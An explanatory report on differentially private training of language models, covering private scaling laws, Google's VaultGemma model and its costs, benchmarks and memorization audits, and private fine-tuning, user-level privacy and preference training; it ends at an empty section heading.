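Suppose a developer has 100 million people's data and ε = 1. Increasing the batch size well beyond 130,000 gains little, because the ratio of noise to batch size is already near its floor. If the developer then gets data from ten times as many people but keeps the same batch size, the floor drops tenfold but the ratio hardly changes. To benefit from the new data, the developer also needs batches about ten times larger, and so about ten times the compute per step. A larger ε also lowers the floor, but the developer again needs a larger batch to reach it.

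### A billion people for a billion parameters

In McKenna and colleagues' closing example, a developer could train a billion-parameter model optimally under DP by collecting data from a billion people, setting ε at about 10, a value they call generous, and using about 10²³ operations. That is about 17 trillion tokens, or 33 sequences of 512 tokens per person. Without privacy, the same compute could train a model of about 20 billion parameters on about two billion sequences.

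Even this example goes beyond the paper's experiments, whose largest model had 778 million parameters. Training that model for 128,000 steps takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 300 times less than the example needs. For a billion people and the same compute as the example, the paper's table also gives a smaller optimal model, with 330 million parameters, at ε = 4 or 16. A billion parameters may be nearly as good, since the optimum is broad, but the paper does not show this.

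Frontier models use far more compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. A commenter adds that the statement concerns most of the Claude models released in 2026, so Anthropic's largest may have used more.

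A budget of 10²⁶ operations is 1,000 times that of the billion-parameter example and about 300,000 times that of the largest run used to fit the scaling law. If the range of 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter still applied, the private model would have between 13 billion and 130 billion parameters, compared with about 900 billion at the ordinary ratio. It would train on between 130 trillion and 1.3 quadrillion tokens. Google's dataset for Gemma 2, an open model from 2024, has 13 trillion tokens, so training would take 10 to 100 passes over it. Because the best ratio increases with compute, the smaller model is more likely.

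The curves do not establish whether the additional compute would help at all. For a billion people, they level off at around 10²³ operations, which would make almost all of a frontier compute budget useless. But this plateau may come from the limits of the fit. In eight of the appendix's twenty cases, the best model has exactly 330 million parameters, and with a billion people the loss falls only from 1.23 to 1.20 as ε rises from 4 to 64. The noise at these settings is also close to the lowest level tested. Larger experiments are needed to find where the real plateau is.

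Collecting text from a billion identifiable people would be difficult for almost any company. The requirement is much easier to meet if the privacy unit is a sequence, because 13 trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google used this unit for VaultGemma, its billion-parameter private model, so the privacy guarantee does not cover everything a person wrote.

### Assumptions behind the curves

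The scaling law describes people who each contribute one sequence, but its best configurations use each person's data many times. For 100 million people at ε = 1, a batch of 220,000 over 58,000 steps uses almost 13 billion sequences, or about 130 per person. The experiments never repeated text, because 128,000 steps made slightly less than one pass over the data. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that their results best describe user-level DP with an endless supply of new text from each person. Someone training on one short document per person should expect a higher loss than the curves predict, because models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text.

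The assumption that only the noise-batch ratio matters also failed one of the researchers' own tests. They trained their smallest model with different real batch sizes while holding the ratio fixed. Larger batches did slightly better at low noise, as expected, but smaller batches did better at higher noise, and the researchers could not explain why. At a ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, the final loss on training text was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. They ruled out a poorly chosen learning rate as the cause and found the same pattern in separate software with a 30-million-parameter model that predicts the next token. The effect was weaker in a larger BERT model. The predictions for batches of several hundred thousand are based on runs with batches of 1,024, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

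Using BERT is another limitation, because it learns to fill gaps in text, while current chatbots predict the next token. All the main runs also used the same optimizer, a private version of Adam, and the same sequence length. Shorter sequences give the model less context but leave more compute for larger batches, so a different length could change the best configuration.

VaultGemma provides the best evidence that the method works beyond BERT. Its developers changed the original procedure in three ways. They trained each configuration at seven learning rates and estimated the best one from a fitted curve, used separate runs of five different lengths instead of intermediate losses, and fitted the effect of training length before the rest of the law. *VaultGemma* reports that the predicted loss was within 1% of the finished model's loss. The model predicts the next token, and its training took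 about 3 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula. This is a good test of the method at a billion parameters, but one successful prediction adds little evidence that the method works at frontier scale.

### Better optimizers and better noise

McKenna and colleagues expected that a better optimizer might improve the results without changing the basic relationships. A promising candidate was Muon, a recent optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across its different directions. Other researchers have used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) tested a private version on a 30-million-parameter GPT model at ε = 8. They used 600 million tokens of web text, and the privacy unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

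Muon was the best optimizer at every batch size without privacy, but with DP it was best only for batches of up to 256. Adam achieved the lowest loss overall under DP.

| | Without DP | With DP at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best batch size | 32 to 64 | 1,024 to 4,096 |
| Adam's loss at a batch of 1,024 | 4.82 | 6.33 |
| Muon's loss | 4.10 at a batch of 1,024 | 6.51 at its best batch, 2,048 |
| Gap between optimizers | 0.9 between Muon and SGD | at most 0.25 among four methods |

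Clipping mostly shortens the gradient, and Muon's update does not depend on the gradient's length, so clipping is not the main problem for Muon. The noise may be a greater problem. Wang and colleagues point out that the signal in a gradient is concentrated in a few directions while privacy noise is spread across all of them, so an optimizer that strengthens weak directions is likely to strengthen noise too.

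Gaponov and colleagues confirm that batch size matters most, but they trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, in one pass through the data. For a million people at ε = 4, the best configuration under the private scaling law is about 4,100 tokens per parameter and a batch of 23,000. Their comparison of optimizers might therefore change with a better configuration, especially as each language result comes from a single run. They also cite concurrent work that found large gains for private Muon on images with large batches. In *DP-MicroAdam*, Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025) report that another new optimizer matches or exceeds DP-SGD's accuracy on image benchmarks and in private fine-tuning, but it has been tested mainly outside language pretraining.

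Reducing the noise would address the problem more directly. Google's keyboard models already do this with correlated noise. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) describes how researchers have since replaced the original tree of noise blocks with more efficient patterns, extended the method to repeated passes over the data, and combined it with random sampling of batches.

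Correlated noise is difficult to use with large models for two reasons. First, many correlation schemes need extra memory to keep track of earlier noise for every parameter. *DP-λCGD* (2026) describes a scheme that needs no additional memory and, for the larger models tested, took at most 2% longer than DP-SGD. Its proven error is lower than that of independent noise but higher than that of the best possible scheme. Second, ε is hard to calculate when a developer combines correlated noise with random batches, because the usual proofs require the noise in each step to be independent. Existing calculations rely on simulations that can require too much computation when ε is small. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) offers two ways to compute bounds without simulation.

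How much correlated noise could help private pretraining depends on the noise multiplier. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that when the multiplier is large enough, random sampling with independent noise reduces the noise more than correlation does. Correlation is therefore more promising for runs with a lot of data and a small multiplier, such as VaultGemma's, which used 0.61. Once batches are large, halving the noise at the same ε would help as much as doubling the number of people who contribute data, so a developer with 500 million contributors could match the quality that now requires a billion.

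## VaultGemma: a billion-parameter model pretrained privately

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy (DP), so its privacy guarantee covers the pretraining text. Developers more often apply DP only when they fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on a smaller dataset, which leaves the pretraining text unprotected.

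In the model card, Google called VaultGemma the largest and best-performing open model of its kind, to Google's knowledge, at the time of release. No developer appears to have published a larger one since. Sinha (2026), one of the model's developers, still presented it as the proof that DP works at production scale in a conference talk nine months after the release, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

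### Half a million sequences per step

VaultGemma has a similar design to Gemma 2 and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. Google had already filtered some personal information out of this text, so DP was an additional protection.

Google cut the text into short sequences of 1,024 tokens to save computation, which it used for larger batches. It chose the other settings using the private scaling laws. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614, so the noise-batch ratio was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

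The privacy accountant assumes Poisson subsampling, a form of random sampling that gave each sequence a chance of about 1 in 24,500 of entering a given batch. Batch sizes therefore vary from step to step, but the chips run fastest when every batch is the same size. According to its announcement, *VaultGemma*, Google first loaded the data in uniform batches and then switched to truncated Poisson subsampling.

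1. Draw each sequence independently with the fixed probability.
2. If the batch is smaller than the number of slots on the chips, fill the empty slots with padding, which adds nothing to the gradient.
3. If the batch is larger, drop the excess sequences.

The technical report, *VaultGemma*, does not give the number of slots, but it follows from the report's other figures. Each of 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, for a total of 524,288 slots. (The report also describes the chips as a 2 × 16 × 16 arrangement, but that would be only 512 chips, too few for a batch of this size.) On average 1.2% of the slots were empty, consistent with the report's statement that padding took up less than 2%.

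The size of a random batch has a standard deviation of about 720, so the program would drop something only if a batch were almost nine standard deviations above the average, which would never happen in practice. VaultGemma's ε therefore describes the sampling that Google actually used.

### The bill

The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes over the data. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that an ordinary model of the same size needs far less computation.

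| | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 53 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Operations | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Chips | 2,048 (TPUv6e) | 512 (TPUv5e, an older type) |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | About 32,000 tokens |

Private training took about 27 times as many operations. With that many operations, Google could have trained the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which saw 4 trillion tokens, about three times.

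These ratios overstate the difference somewhat. Google trained the Gemma 3 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each token, and the figures leave out the compute used to run the larger model. But private training also makes distillation harder to use. If the larger model had trained on the same text without DP, it could pass on what it had memorized, and the small model's privacy guarantee would no longer hold.

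Training VaultGemma was still inexpensive by industry standards. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 1,600 times as many operations. A large developer can easily afford a private model of this size, and the more serious question is how capable a model it gets for the money.

### Scores close to GPT-2's

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. All three are pretrained models without instruction tuning. The table also includes the score expected from random guessing.

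| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose how a scene continues | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical problems | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
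| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia without answer choices | 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma barely beats guessing on ARC-Challenge, and its BoolQ score is no better than that of a program that always answers yes, since about 62% of the answers are yes. It keeps about 80% of Gemma 3's margin over guessing on SocialIQA, the most of any of these tests, but only 28% on TriviaQA. One would expect DP to lower TriviaQA scores more, because trivia questions depend on particular facts that may appear in only a few places in the training data.

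Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from "roughly five years ago". GPT-2 dates from 2019, so six years would be more accurate, and it beats VaultGemma on three of the six tests run on both. One of those three results, on ARC-Challenge, is doubtful because GPT-2 also scores higher than Gemma 3, which is surprising for so old a model and may be a mistake. The model card also says the HellaSwag test included ten worked examples, while the technical report says it included none.

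None of these comparisons isolates the effect of DP. Gemma 3 1B was trained on different data and with distillation, and GPT-2 was trained on much less data. Google did not report the cleanest baseline, which would be VaultGemma's own architecture trained on the same sequences without clipping or noise. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on VaultGemma's data mixture, scores 60.4 on TriviaQA according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), but it has more than twice as many parameters.

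### Facts in free text

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models state something false, which multiple-choice scores do not show. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the text. A second language model then split the text into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the article supported.

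| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and related topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

In the science row, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though Wikipedia's editors created those articles after 2020. The articles were therefore probably in VaultGemma's training data and cannot have been in GPT-2's. VaultGemma did clearly better on AI products, most of which did not exist when GPT-2 was trained, so private training did not entirely prevent it from learning new facts. The automated checker agreed only moderately with human judges in another part of the study, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

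In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts and varied how often each fact appeared. With an ε of 13 or less, the models learned none of the facts, even after 900 repetitions. That threshold can't apply to VaultGemma, which answered some trivia questions correctly at ε = 2. The experiment had only about 580 training sentences per pass, so its batches were at most about a thousandth the size of VaultGemma's, and the noise was correspondingly harder to overcome. Both results fit the rule that a privately trained model learns a fact only if it recurs often enough, and the number of repetitions needed depends on the noise-batch ratio.

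### What ε = 2 covers

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. It compares the real training run with one in which a blank replaces that sequence, which is close to the add-or-remove rule. In its announcement, Google explains informally that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

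For a single sequence, this is a strong guarantee by the standards of the field. δ is slightly above 1/N (7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ for about 12.7 billion sequences), which is less conservative than the usual advice, but this is a minor weakness with Gaussian noise. The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which Google built without DP.

Google made the training sequences by packing short documents together and splitting long ones, so one sequence may contain texts by several people, while a 10,000-token article fills about ten sequences. Google also sampled its better sources more heavily, so a single document could enter the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. The web may add further copies, since the same text often appears on many pages.

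Group privacy gives the protection that remains when a text appears in k sequences. The last column uses the membership test from the first section.

| Sequences containing the text | ε | δ | Most members a test can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | more than 99.9% |
| 7 | 14 | 0.0009 | more than 99.9% |
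| 10 | 20 | 0.53 | practically no limit |
| 11 | 22 | more than 1 | no limit |

At eleven copies δ exceeds 1, so the inequality would hold for any training method, even one with no privacy protection. The guarantee protects against extraction at slightly higher numbers of copies than it does against membership inference. If a random ten-digit number appears in seven sequences, the guarantee still limits an attacker's chance of producing it to about 0.1%, but at ten sequences the limit is above 50%.

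This is a worst-case calculation, and the real protection is probably better. Each copy of a text enters only about one batch in 24,500, so two copies rarely fall into the same batch. Privacy accounting that included this fact would probably give a smaller loss. The technical report contains no such calculation, so a person whose address appears on a dozen web pages has no published guarantee.

### Counting people instead

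Google acknowledges that user-level DP would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom. This is usually unclear for web text, since many pages have no named author. Much of what the web contains about a person was also written by somebody else, so even a guarantee covering everything a person wrote would not cover everything about them.

If Google could nevertheless assign all 13 trillion tokens to their authors, the number of protected units N would fall from 12.7 billion sequences to the number of people, and the lowest noise-batch ratio achievable at any batch size would rise by the same factor. VaultGemma's ratio of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ was more than ten times the minimum for its data because its batch size limited it, so the minimum could rise somewhat before it became the limit.

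With a billion authors, each contributing about 13,000 tokens, the minimum noise-batch ratio would be about 1 × 10⁻⁶, and training would need somewhat more noise than VaultGemma had. With 100 million authors, the minimum would be about 1 × 10⁻⁵, roughly eight times VaultGemma's ratio, and increasing the batch size could not lower it. To match VaultGemma's noise level, Google would have to raise ε to about 20. If it kept ε low instead, the scaling laws predict a much higher loss.

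The published ε therefore depended heavily on using sequences as the unit of privacy. If a developer trained on messages from a hundred million users, the data would have clear owners and the developer would have a much better reason to protect those people. But with each user as one unit, it would have less than a hundredth as many units as Google had.

### No memorization in a million samples

Google has tested each generation of Gemma for memorization in nearly the same way. *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024) reports the usual 50-token extraction test, run on 10,000 documents from each part of the training data. A continuation counted as exact memorization if every token matched and as approximate memorization if it differed by up to 10%. The first Gemma models memorized about as much as PaLM, an earlier Google model of comparable size.

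Later models memorized less even without DP. *Gemma 2* reports rates below 0.1%, with more memorization of code, Wikipedia and scientific text than of other sources. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives much lower rates, and its one-billion-parameter model memorized less than the larger ones. Google's automatic detector flagged a tiny fraction of the text memorized by Gemma 2 models as personal information, all of it in the less severe categories, and found none in the text memorized by Gemma 3 models.

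Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples and found no memorization, exact or approximate, although the model used the older Gemma 2 recipe. If the samples were independent, zero hits in a million means the true memorization rate is very likely below three in a million. That is an impressive result for average text, but it still allows for up to about 38,000 memorized sequences among the 12.7 billion, and a random sample gives little indication of which ones they might be.

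### The audit of repeated text

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for memorization where it was most likely, using a public benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large open collection of training text. Each passage is 100 tokens long and appears at least five times in the Pile, where its first half is always followed by the same text. The benchmark excludes passages that merely repeat themselves. After converting the passages to VaultGemma's tokens, the researchers had 14,460 left.

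| Model | Exact, one attempt | Within 10%, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of the passages exactly. When the researchers asked for 75 further tokens instead of 50, it still reproduced 4.3%, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B.

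This does not contradict the guarantee. Under group privacy, a text that appears five times has an ε of 10, and one that appears eleven times has no guarantee. Passages that recur five times in the Pile may well recur more often in Google's much larger dataset, and repetition is a main cause of memorization.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Google's own test either, because a random sample contains mostly text with few copies. But the two results are consistent only if passages like those in the benchmark are very rare in Google's data. At a reproduction rate of 7.6%, just 40 of them among the million samples should have produced about three hits. Google's filtering may have removed most such text, or its test may have treated standard passages such as software licences differently, but checking this would require the training data.

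The same gap limits what the audit can show about memorization. Diwan and colleagues did not know whether, or how many times, a given passage appeared in VaultGemma's training data. Some matches may also be false positives of the kind Cooper and colleagues measured. In a second experiment, 2 of 200 outputs contained contact details that matched real people. The researchers say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

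The VaultGemma paper concludes that DP reduces memorization, since VaultGemma's rate is about 30% below that of Gemma 2 2B. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Gemma 2 2B is more than twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. A model that is worse at predicting text in general will also reproduce less of its training data, whether or not it was trained with DP.

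To measure what DP contributed, Google would have to train a matching model without noise and test both on passages with a known number of copies in the training data. It could then report the memorization rate for each number of copies, which would show users how many copies a passage can have before the protection fails in practice, whereas the group-privacy table only shows where the proven guarantee ends.

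## Private fine-tuning and private synthetic text

An organisation with sensitive records can usually fine-tune a language model that already writes fluent text instead of pretraining one. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further, in this case on the sensitive records. If the organisation does this with DP-SGD, the differential privacy (DP) guarantee covers only those records. Private fine-tuning loses far less accuracy than private pretraining and can work with tens of thousands of records instead of billions.

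### Why fine-tuning tolerates more noise

A language model learns grammar, vocabulary and a good deal about the world during pretraining, so it only has to learn a task or a style from the private records. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit of pretraining by training GPT-2 to turn table entries about restaurants into sentences, using about 42,000 examples. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text from 0 to 100. At ε = 8, the pretrained model scored 63.2 after fine-tuning, while the same network trained from scratch scored 24.2. Fine-tuning the pretrained model without differential privacy gave a score of 69.5.

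Private fine-tuning also changes the model only slightly. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles about science and AI. They measured the loss at points on a straight line between the original parameters and the new ones. Along this line, the loss rose by at most 0.012 for the model trained with ε = 8, compared with 0.082 for ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the private model stayed close to the original. Its predictions still changed more on the new articles than on text from pretraining, so it had learned something from the private data.

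Fine-tuning can tolerate a lot of noise. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) used a noise multiplier of 0.65 and batches of 2,000 examples on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their noise-batch ratio was about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 270 times VaultGemma's, but accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues thought that training few parameters was part of the reason. They froze the original parameters and trained a small number of new ones. Their best method on the larger model, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to each large parameter matrix. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, two thin matrices of width 16 contain about 33,000 numbers instead of about a million. The noise affects only these new numbers and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

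Li and colleagues found that this explanation is wrong. When they trained every parameter of GPT-2 on the restaurant task at ε = 8, it scored about the same as with LoRA (63.2 against 63.4). Yu and colleagues had reached only 53.1% on MNLI when they trained all the parameters of a smaller model, but they later attributed this to poor settings and low numerical precision. Li and colleagues got about 83% from the same model. Training fewer parameters saves memory, but it doesn't explain why private fine-tuning is accurate. One hypothesis is that the useful changes lie in a few directions, so noise in the others does little harm. Yu and colleagues left the question open.

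### From 2022 to 2026

Both papers appeared at a 2022 conference and changed many researchers' view of what DP could do for language models. The table shows the accuracy they report for RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters) on four standard classification tasks. The privacy unit is one training example.

| Task | No DP | Yu, ε = 6.7, under 1% of parameters | Li, ε = 8, all parameters | Li, ε = 3, all parameters |
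|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 90.2 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 96.4 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 92.2 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 94.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

The losses look small in percentage points but larger as relative increases in error. On QQP, the error rate of Yu and colleagues' model rose from 7.8% to 12.6%, an increase of about 60%. But Li and colleagues lost at most about one point when they tightened ε from 8 to 3, so a developer who accepts the initial loss from private training can get much stronger privacy with little further loss.

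Larger models lost less performance when fine-tuned with DP. On MNLI, DP lowered the score of the 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa by 4.1 points and that of the large version by 2.4. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-2 models describe entries from a more varied set of tables, the loss in BLEU shrank from 5.1 points at 345 million parameters to 4.3 at 1.5 billion. Private pretraining favours small models, but fine-tuning can start from a large model that someone else has already trained.

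Much of the improvement over earlier attempts came from better settings. Li and colleagues found that private fine-tuning needs large batches and large steps, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses small ones. They also rephrased classification to resemble pretraining. For a film review, the model fills in the blank in "It is ___", and the program compares the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". This change alone raised accuracy on SST-2 by three to five points. In a test of casual conversation, human judges gave a privately fine-tuned model an average score of 3.09 at ε = 8 and 2.82 at ε = 3, compared with 3.26 for the ordinary version. The margins of error were about 0.25, so only the ε = 3 model looks clearly worse.

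The gap has not closed since. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports losses of several points on GLUE, which includes these four tasks, even with LoRA. It attributes them partly to the fragility of large pretrained models, whose parameters vary in how well they tolerate noise. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller that learns during training where and when to allocate the privacy budget. On models from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the controller improved performance on downstream tasks by an average of 5.6% over other private methods at the same ε. It also reached their final quality with 13% to 43% of the updates. Both gains are relative to other private methods, not to non-private fine-tuning.

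### Memory and speed

As in pretraining, clipping seems to require a separate gradient for each example. For GPT-2, ten of these gradients take up about 1.5 GB for the vocabulary layer alone. Yu and colleagues avoided most of this memory use by training few parameters. On one GPU, full private fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large took 27.9 GB of memory and 715 seconds per pass through SST-2, while private LoRA took 6.1 GB and 271 seconds.

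Li and colleagues found a way to train all the parameters without storing the copies, which they called ghost clipping.

1. Run the model on the batch and work backwards through it, as in ordinary training. For each layer this yields the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs.
2. Calculate the length of each example's gradient from those two quantities. The full gradient is their product, but its length can be found without multiplying them out.
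3. Divide the clip norm by this length to get the factor by which each example has to shrink, or use 1 if the gradient is already short enough.
4. Multiply each example's loss by its factor and work backwards a second time. The result is the sum of the clipped gradients.

The second backward pass takes extra time, but memory use is almost the same as in ordinary training and about a third of what Opacus, a standard software package for DP, uses. *Private Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Tang, 2024) avoids computing gradients altogether. At each step, the program picks a random direction, measures how the loss changes along it and moves the parameters along it by an amount based on that change. The direction contains no private information, so only the amount, a single number per step, needs noise.

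### Protecting a person instead of an example

A guarantee that covers one email gives little protection to someone who contributes hundreds. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* demonstrates an attack that uses a few samples of a person's writing, not necessarily ones used in training, to infer whether the developer fine-tuned on that person's data. In some experiments the attack was almost always right.

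Two papers examine how to protect people instead. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses about 240,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and counts each sender as one unit. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) uses 136 million posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, and 708,000 news articles grouped by web domain. Both papers compare the same two methods.

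In the first method, the developer keeps at most k examples from each person, discards the rest and runs ordinary DP-SGD, sampling individual examples and adding enough noise to hide k of them at once. The second method samples people instead. At each step, the program draws a random set of people, averages the gradients of up to k examples from each, clips each person's average and adds noise. Each person then counts as one record under the definition of differential privacy, so the usual accounting applies directly. The program can also draw different examples each time a person is sampled, so it doesn't have to discard the others permanently.

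The cap k is the main choice in the first method. Half of the Enron senders wrote at most two emails in the dataset, but one wrote 5,049. Under the simple rule that ε grows in proportion to the number of records, giving that sender an ε of 8 without a cap would require an ε of 0.0016 per email. With a cap of ten, an ε of 0.8 per email is enough. But a low cap discards most of the data and biases what remains, because it removes nearly everything the most active writers wrote. A cap of two keeps at most about 15% of the Enron emails.

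The next table gives the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned with LoRA on randomly chosen emails. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better.

| Emails per sender | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.7 | 32.0 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 30.9 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
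| 10 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 19.5 |

Without noise, more emails always help. At ε = 1, going from five emails to ten makes the model worse because the added noise outweighs the added data. Ten is the best choice only at ε = 8. Charles and colleagues found that a cap near the median number of examples per person worked well for both of their datasets at every ε they tried. A developer can estimate that median privately instead of training a series of models to find the cap.

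Charles and colleagues also showed that sampling examples needs much less noise than previously thought. Their accountant, unlike the general rule for group privacy, uses the fact that one person's examples rarely enter the same batch, so ε grows almost in proportion to k instead of exponentially.

Sampling people has a different advantage, because averaging one person's gradients can reduce the noise the developer must add. If 16 of a person's gradients, each of length 1, point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of only about 1/4, so the developer can clip at 1/4 and add a quarter as much noise. Averaging gains nothing if all 16 point the same way, so the method works best when each person's examples are varied. Charles and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of compute, it was better to include more people in each batch, up to about 512, before taking a second example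 from anyone.

Sampling people did better than sampling examples in most of Charles and colleagues' comparisons on a model with 350 million parameters. Its advantage was largest on Stack Overflow when ε was small or compute was plentiful. The evidence is less clear for the news articles. The paper also reports an advantage at small ε for these, but Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, list stronger privacy among the exceptions to that advantage. Chua and colleagues, who adopted the improved accounting, found differences of less than 1% between the two methods after tuning both. Sampling examples may be a reasonable choice for a developer who already has software for ordinary DP-SGD, because it requires hardly any changes.

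The number of people matters much more than the choice of method. On Stack Overflow, private fine-tuning clearly beat the pretrained model without fine-tuning at every ε tested. On the Enron data, which have about 18,000 senders, the best perplexity at ε = 8 was 28.3, about 50% above the 18.6 that the same method reached without noise. Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned on 9,600 passages from book summaries, treating each book as one unit, which gave only about 184 units. With so few units, the model learned little under noise, and raising ε from 0.5 to 8 only lowered perplexity from 27.4 to 27.0. Training without noise reached 24.1.

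These figures have caveats. Charles and colleagues shuffled their data instead of sampling at random, and for the news articles they calculated ε as if there were ten times as many domains as there were. They say the shuffling is acceptable for comparing algorithms but not for protecting real people. Counting only the sender of an email also leaves the recipient unprotected, though the text may be about them. *It's My Data Too* (Wu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) defines a guarantee for examples that belong to several people and studies how to choose a subset of the data in which nobody appears too often. Treating examples as shared is probably more realistic for chats, emails and medical correspondence.

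### Training on preferences

Chatbot developers also train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the judged pairs. The prompts may come from real users, and the judgements can reveal political or personal views.

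Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, made the first attempt to align language models through reinforcement learning under DP. They tested it on writing positive reviews and on producing summaries that people prefer, and called the results competitive. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies a private version of a standard optimizer to each stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer who uses the human judgements only to train the reward model, and trains it under DP, can then train the chatbot on that model's scores without using more of the privacy budget.

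According to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), most methods add DP to an existing way of training on preferences. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), one of the most recent, reports performance comparable to ordinary DPO on several benchmarks and model families. Preference data may suit DP well because a chatbot has to learn what most people like rather than what one person said. But the guarantee covers only the preference in a single record, so someone who rates thousands of answers gets much less protection. The method also does not yet extend to multi-turn conversations, the most common way to use a chatbot.

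### Is public text public?

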